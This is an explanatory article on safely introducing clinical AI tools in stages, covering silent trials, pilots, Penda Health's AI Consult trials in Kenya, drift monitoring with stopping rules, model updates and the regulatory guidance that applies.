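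A silent trial also tests the tool's technical setup. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what to check: whether the inputs arrive reliably, how often data are missing, whether results come too late and whether the number of alerts is workable.

In the invented hospital, 1,000 scans take about five weeks and contain about 50 bleeds. If the tool flags 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The two ends of that interval describe very different tools. At 78%, the tool would leave 110 bleeds a year unflagged, and radiologists would have to catch 85% of them to break even with unaided reading. At 97%, it would leave only 15, and the hospital would be no worse off even if radiologists missed them all. (Both figures assume that they miss 1% of flagged bleeds.)

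The test on past scans is more precise. If the tool flags 450 of 500 stored bleeds, the interval is about 87% to 92%. The silent trial is therefore mainly for detecting a large drop in performance, like the kidney model's. Fifty bleeds are enough for that, because a result of 30 out of 50 would rule out a sensitivity of 90%. To narrow the live estimate to within 4 points either way, the hospital would need about 215 bleeds, which would take more than five months and delay any benefit to patients.

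Somebody has to establish which scans show a bleed. If the hospital takes the radiologists' reports as the truth, it will count a correct flag on a bleed they missed as a false alarm. About one such bleed will turn up in 1,000 scans, and leaving that patient untreated to avoid affecting the trial would be indefensible. A radiologist outside the clinical team should therefore review flagged scans that were reported as showing no bleed, about four each working day, and phone the treating doctor if there is one. Bleeds that both the tool and the first radiologist miss will still go uncounted.

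Rare failures are harder to exclude. Suppose that none of the 1,000 scans gets a flag meant for another patient. If such a mix-up has probability *p* on each scan, the chance of seeing none in *n* scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

This is the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean scans, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 30 mix-ups a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean scans, which would take three years. The rule also assumes that the fault is equally likely on every scan. A mix-up that happens only when the network restarts might never occur in a five-week trial. For hazards like this, an interlock that compares patient numbers gives better protection than a longer trial.

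However long it runs, a silent trial cannot show how users respond to the tool, so the tool could perform perfectly in the trial and still make radiologists careless. Some published silent trials also used measures of no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic, according to a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). No formal guidelines for these trials existed when the review came out in February 2026. An international project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. The project's founding paper, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), identifies local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap in current knowledge.

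### The first patients

The pilot is the first stage in which the tool can change what happens to a patient. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, use the term *technology-induced errors* for medical errors that arise from a technology's design, its installation or the new routines that develop around it. Conventional software testing misses them because they often appear only under the urgency of real care. One of their examples is a 2018 NHS chatbot meant to direct patients to the right service. It misread what patients wrote, missed symptoms and increased unnecessary use of emergency services.

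In a month, three radiologists read about 250 head CTs. Of these, 12 or 13 show a bleed, and the tool fails to flag about one of them. This is too few bleeds to measure the catch rate on real patients, but the pilot can show whether the users follow the protocol, how long their first readings take, how often they use the emergency override and where the software makes their work harder. Someone should sit beside them for some shifts, including at night. *DECIDE-AI*, a reporting guideline for early live studies of AI decision support, covers the setting, the users, the workflow, the interaction between people and AI, and any safety problems. A hospital can use these headings for its own report even if it doesn't publish the results.

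### How Penda Health introduced a safety net

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that uses AI Consult to check its clinicians' work, introduced its decision support in stages. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda started with simple rule-based reminders in 2019. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some conditions.

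The first version built on an LLM followed in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and rated none of the outputs unsafe, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the second version, from January 2025, GPT-4o automatically reviews the notes so far whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. Clinicians must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but they still make every decision.

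Much of the work went into timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of half-written notes, which produced more red alerts. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Once the tool was live, the many simultaneous requests slowed it down until Penda rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. A silent trial at full volume could have revealed the slow responses, but the awkward conversations and the waiting for warnings appeared only when clinicians used the tool.

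From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. February was a settling-in period, and in March Penda began to promote the tool actively. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits.

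| Reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the tool (95% confidence interval) | Settling-in period | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Investigations | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The clinicians' behaviour changed over the same period. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which a final check was still red. At first it was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in teaching sessions and told all users how their rate compared with their peers'. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since advice on a prescription comes too late once the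 patient has the medicine. The rate fell to 20% among users and stayed at 40% in the other group. Towards the end, it rose again among the users with the highest rates.

The improvement cannot be attributed to coaching alone, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the settling-in period. The error reductions also call for some caution. The physicians judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the reduction may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, which is not a significant difference. The physicians did not know which group each record came from, which guards against some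 bias. But the study was not independent, because OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for it, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and the writing.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result favoured the tool only after adjustment, probably because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. Neither figure establishes a benefit. The trial was large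 enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a modest improvement.

Independent doctors again rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers found 72% of these responses unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and its weak result fits the idea that good advice achieves little without active support for its users, although neither study randomised the coaching. Another possible reason for the weak result is that the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

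Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among the 4,693 patients in its group. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would result in roughly 250 serious harms, so the researchers warn against reading the result as proof of safety.

### Monitoring and rules for stopping

A tool that passes all the earlier stages can still become unsafe. *Drift* is a gradual change in the data, or in how the data relate to the disease, that makes a model less accurate. A new scanner or an older patient population can cause it. In *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, Armoundas and Singh (2026) also warn of "human drift", a change in how people use a device, such as indication creep.

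The hospital should decide in advance which signals will make it investigate and which will make it stop using the tool, because the people who chose the tool will later be tempted to explain away a bad month. The triggers below are invented, but they follow from the earlier figures.

| Signal | Expected | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | About 117 a month | Below 85 or above 150 | Find the cause within a day or hide the flags |
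| Unflagged bleeds that radiologists find | 10 or 11 a quarter | 18 or more | Repeat the test on recent scans |
| Bleeds first read as clear, then confirmed after a flag | 3 a quarter | 9 or more | Check how users do their first readings |
| Seeded errors that the department catches | 168 of 200 | Fewer than 160 | Retrain and retest; hide the flags if the result does not improve |
| Flags on the wrong patient's scan | None | 1 | Switch the tool off at once |

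The number of flags is the fastest signal because staff can count flags without checking which are correct. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect. If sensitivity dropped from 90% to 80%, radiologists who stayed alert would find about 21 unflagged bleeds a quarter on average, and there would be about a 75% chance of reaching the trigger of 18 in the first quarter. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, the count would reach 18 in about 2% of quarters, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms.

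If radiologists search less carefully, they find fewer unflagged bleeds, so this count falls and the tool appears to have improved. The hospital therefore has to read the count alongside the catch rate on seeded errors. Override rates are also ambiguous. When Penda looked into its high "left in red" rate, it had to consider whether clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them, and each explanation called for a different remedy.

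Incident reports provide information that the numerical data lack. At Penda, any member of staff can file one. For each report in the study, the researchers asked whether the tool had caused the harm, had failed to prevent it, or had given a warning that the clinician missed or rejected. If the clinician did not have the tool, they asked whether the alerts it generated but did not show could have prevented the harm. A hospital can use the same questions, but its incident form needs to record whether the tool ran and what it found. Otherwise, reviewers cannot tell whether the tool missed the problem.

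Someone outside the project should be able to stop it. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. In the invented hospital, any radiologist on duty could hide the flags, but only the patient safety committee could restore them. *Experts urge safe implementation of AI in health care through new guidance*, in Medical Economics, summarises Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh's recommendations, which include keeping an inventory of AI systems and preparing a procedure for switching off a faulty one and returning to manual work.

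To withdraw the tool, the hospital switches it off, returns the queue to clinical urgency, tells everyone who relied on the flags and keeps the records for the investigation. It then has to decide whether to reread past patients' scans. If the fault lasted a month, about 720 unflagged scans passed through the tool, and rereading them at three minutes each would take 36 hours. That is little time to spend if the fault may have caused bleeds to be missed. A hospital may also have good reason to retire a tool that has no fault, if monitoring shows that it prevents too few misses to justify the staff time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found only limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

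### When the model changes

A new version can be better on average and still make errors that users don't expect. Suppose the maker updates the haemorrhage tool, and the hospital runs both versions on the same 500 stored scans, each showing a bleed. The old version flags 450 and the new one 460. The new version flags 30 of the 50 bleeds that the old one missed, but it misses 20 that the old one flagged. Sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92%, but half of the new version's 40 misses are new, and the radiologists' training did not cover them.

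After an update, the tool therefore goes back to stage 1. If the new version makes much the same errors as the old one, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one for a few weeks and then switch. If the pattern of errors has changed, the hospital also needs to revise the training, replace the seeded errors and run a short pilot. When the hospital gets a new scanner, it needs to run the same checks on that scanner's images, even though the software has not changed.

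The FDA's *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker update its product without a new application each time, provided it has set out in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. This keeps untested versions off the market, but the maker's tests do not show how one hospital's radiologists will react when an updated version makes different errors from the old one. Armoundas and Singh suggest separating the plan for changes to the product from a plan for changes in its use. A hospital's own checks belong in the second plan.

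A hospital may not control when an LLM changes. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) point out in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* that the model often runs on a vendor's servers, and that its behaviour can shift with the vendor's updates or with changes to local templates. Xu and colleagues would treat any change to the model, the prompt, the knowledge base or the rules as a new version. Penda built AI Consult so that it could easily swap in another model, but a different model may apply the same prompt more strictly and turn many yellow alerts red.

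An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, so running each test case once is not enough. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a case one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. By the rule of three, even 30 runs without a dangerous answer show only that the rate is probably below 10%.

Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of updates and enough time to test a replacement before the vendor retires the old model. If the vendor retires it sooner, the hospital has to work without the tool until the replacement has passed testing. Evidence from the old model does not automatically apply to the new one. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one moment rather than a lasting estimate. It is often unclear which version a study tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence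 as a medical device*, which covers eye-imaging products, found that only 35 of 131 studies (27%) reported the model version.

### What the guidance covers and who follows it

The main guidance documents address different people, so they complement one another more than they compete.

| Guidance | Mainly for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | US hospitals and health systems | Governance teams from several professions, management according to risk, data protection, openness with patients, continuous monitoring |
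| FDA | Manufacturers | The whole life of a device: evidence before sale, planned changes, monitoring afterwards |
| UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Manufacturers | Software and AI as medical devices |
| DECIDE-AI | Researchers running early live studies | Reporting of users, workflow, interaction with the AI and safety problems |

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and research group, first issued joint guidance in September 2025. It comes closest to what a hospital needs for the stages above. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) counts this guidance among the seven most comprehensive frameworks it reviewed. In the UK, the MHRA regulates the product, while NHS England's standard DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess local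 risks.

Many LLM tools fall outside the regulators' part of this system. Armoundas and Singh explain that software that gives recommendations for a specific patient is typically a medical device, while software that organises information for a person who can check it is typically not. A disclaimer does not exempt a product from the rules if its maker promotes it for diagnosis. But a hospital may buy a tool for summarising notes that no regulator has examined, and the hospital's own tests are then the only ones. The Kenyan regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

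Most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias, according to figures that Hussein and colleagues cite. These figures don't cover silent trials or user tests, which are probably rarer because they take more work.

### Hospitals with few scans and few staff

Staged release is hardest for small hospitals. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to be written for large academic centres with their own data scientists. They propose five levels of AI governance, from improvised to leading, so that each organisation can set a target that matches its resources.

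Part of the difficulty is statistical, and more money would not remove it. A hospital that reads 1,000 head CTs a year sees about five bleeds in five weeks. If the tool flags all five, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 48% to 100%. The trigger for unflagged bleeds would not work either, because radiologists would find only about one such bleed a quarter.

Such a hospital can test the tool on more bleeds by using stored scans, since five years of them contain about 250. If the scanner has changed in that time, the hospital can pool its recent scans with those of neighbouring hospitals that use the same version of the tool. A shared team could analyse the results and watch for drift across all the sites. The hospital still has to check locally that flags reach the right patient and that the two radiologists on its rota notice unflagged bleeds, because another hospital's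 results cannot show either. A few weeks of silent running and a user test with scans from a shared bank would cover both checks.

For LLM tools, Miura and colleagues propose minimum safeguards that even clinics with few resources could manage. The output is advice only, a person reviews every message before a patient receives it, and an authorised prescriber approves every medication change and order. An experienced nurse does the first review. They insist on protected time for review, because otherwise it becomes unpaid extra work that nobody sees.

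That time may cost far more than the software. In the Kenyan trial, the LLM cost about four US cents per patient, but Penda also had its own quality team and a system for following more than 8,000 model calls a day. A small clinic can pay for the LLM but not for a team and system like these. If it cannot find the staff for even the minimum monitoring, it has good reason to wait until a larger organisation will share the work.
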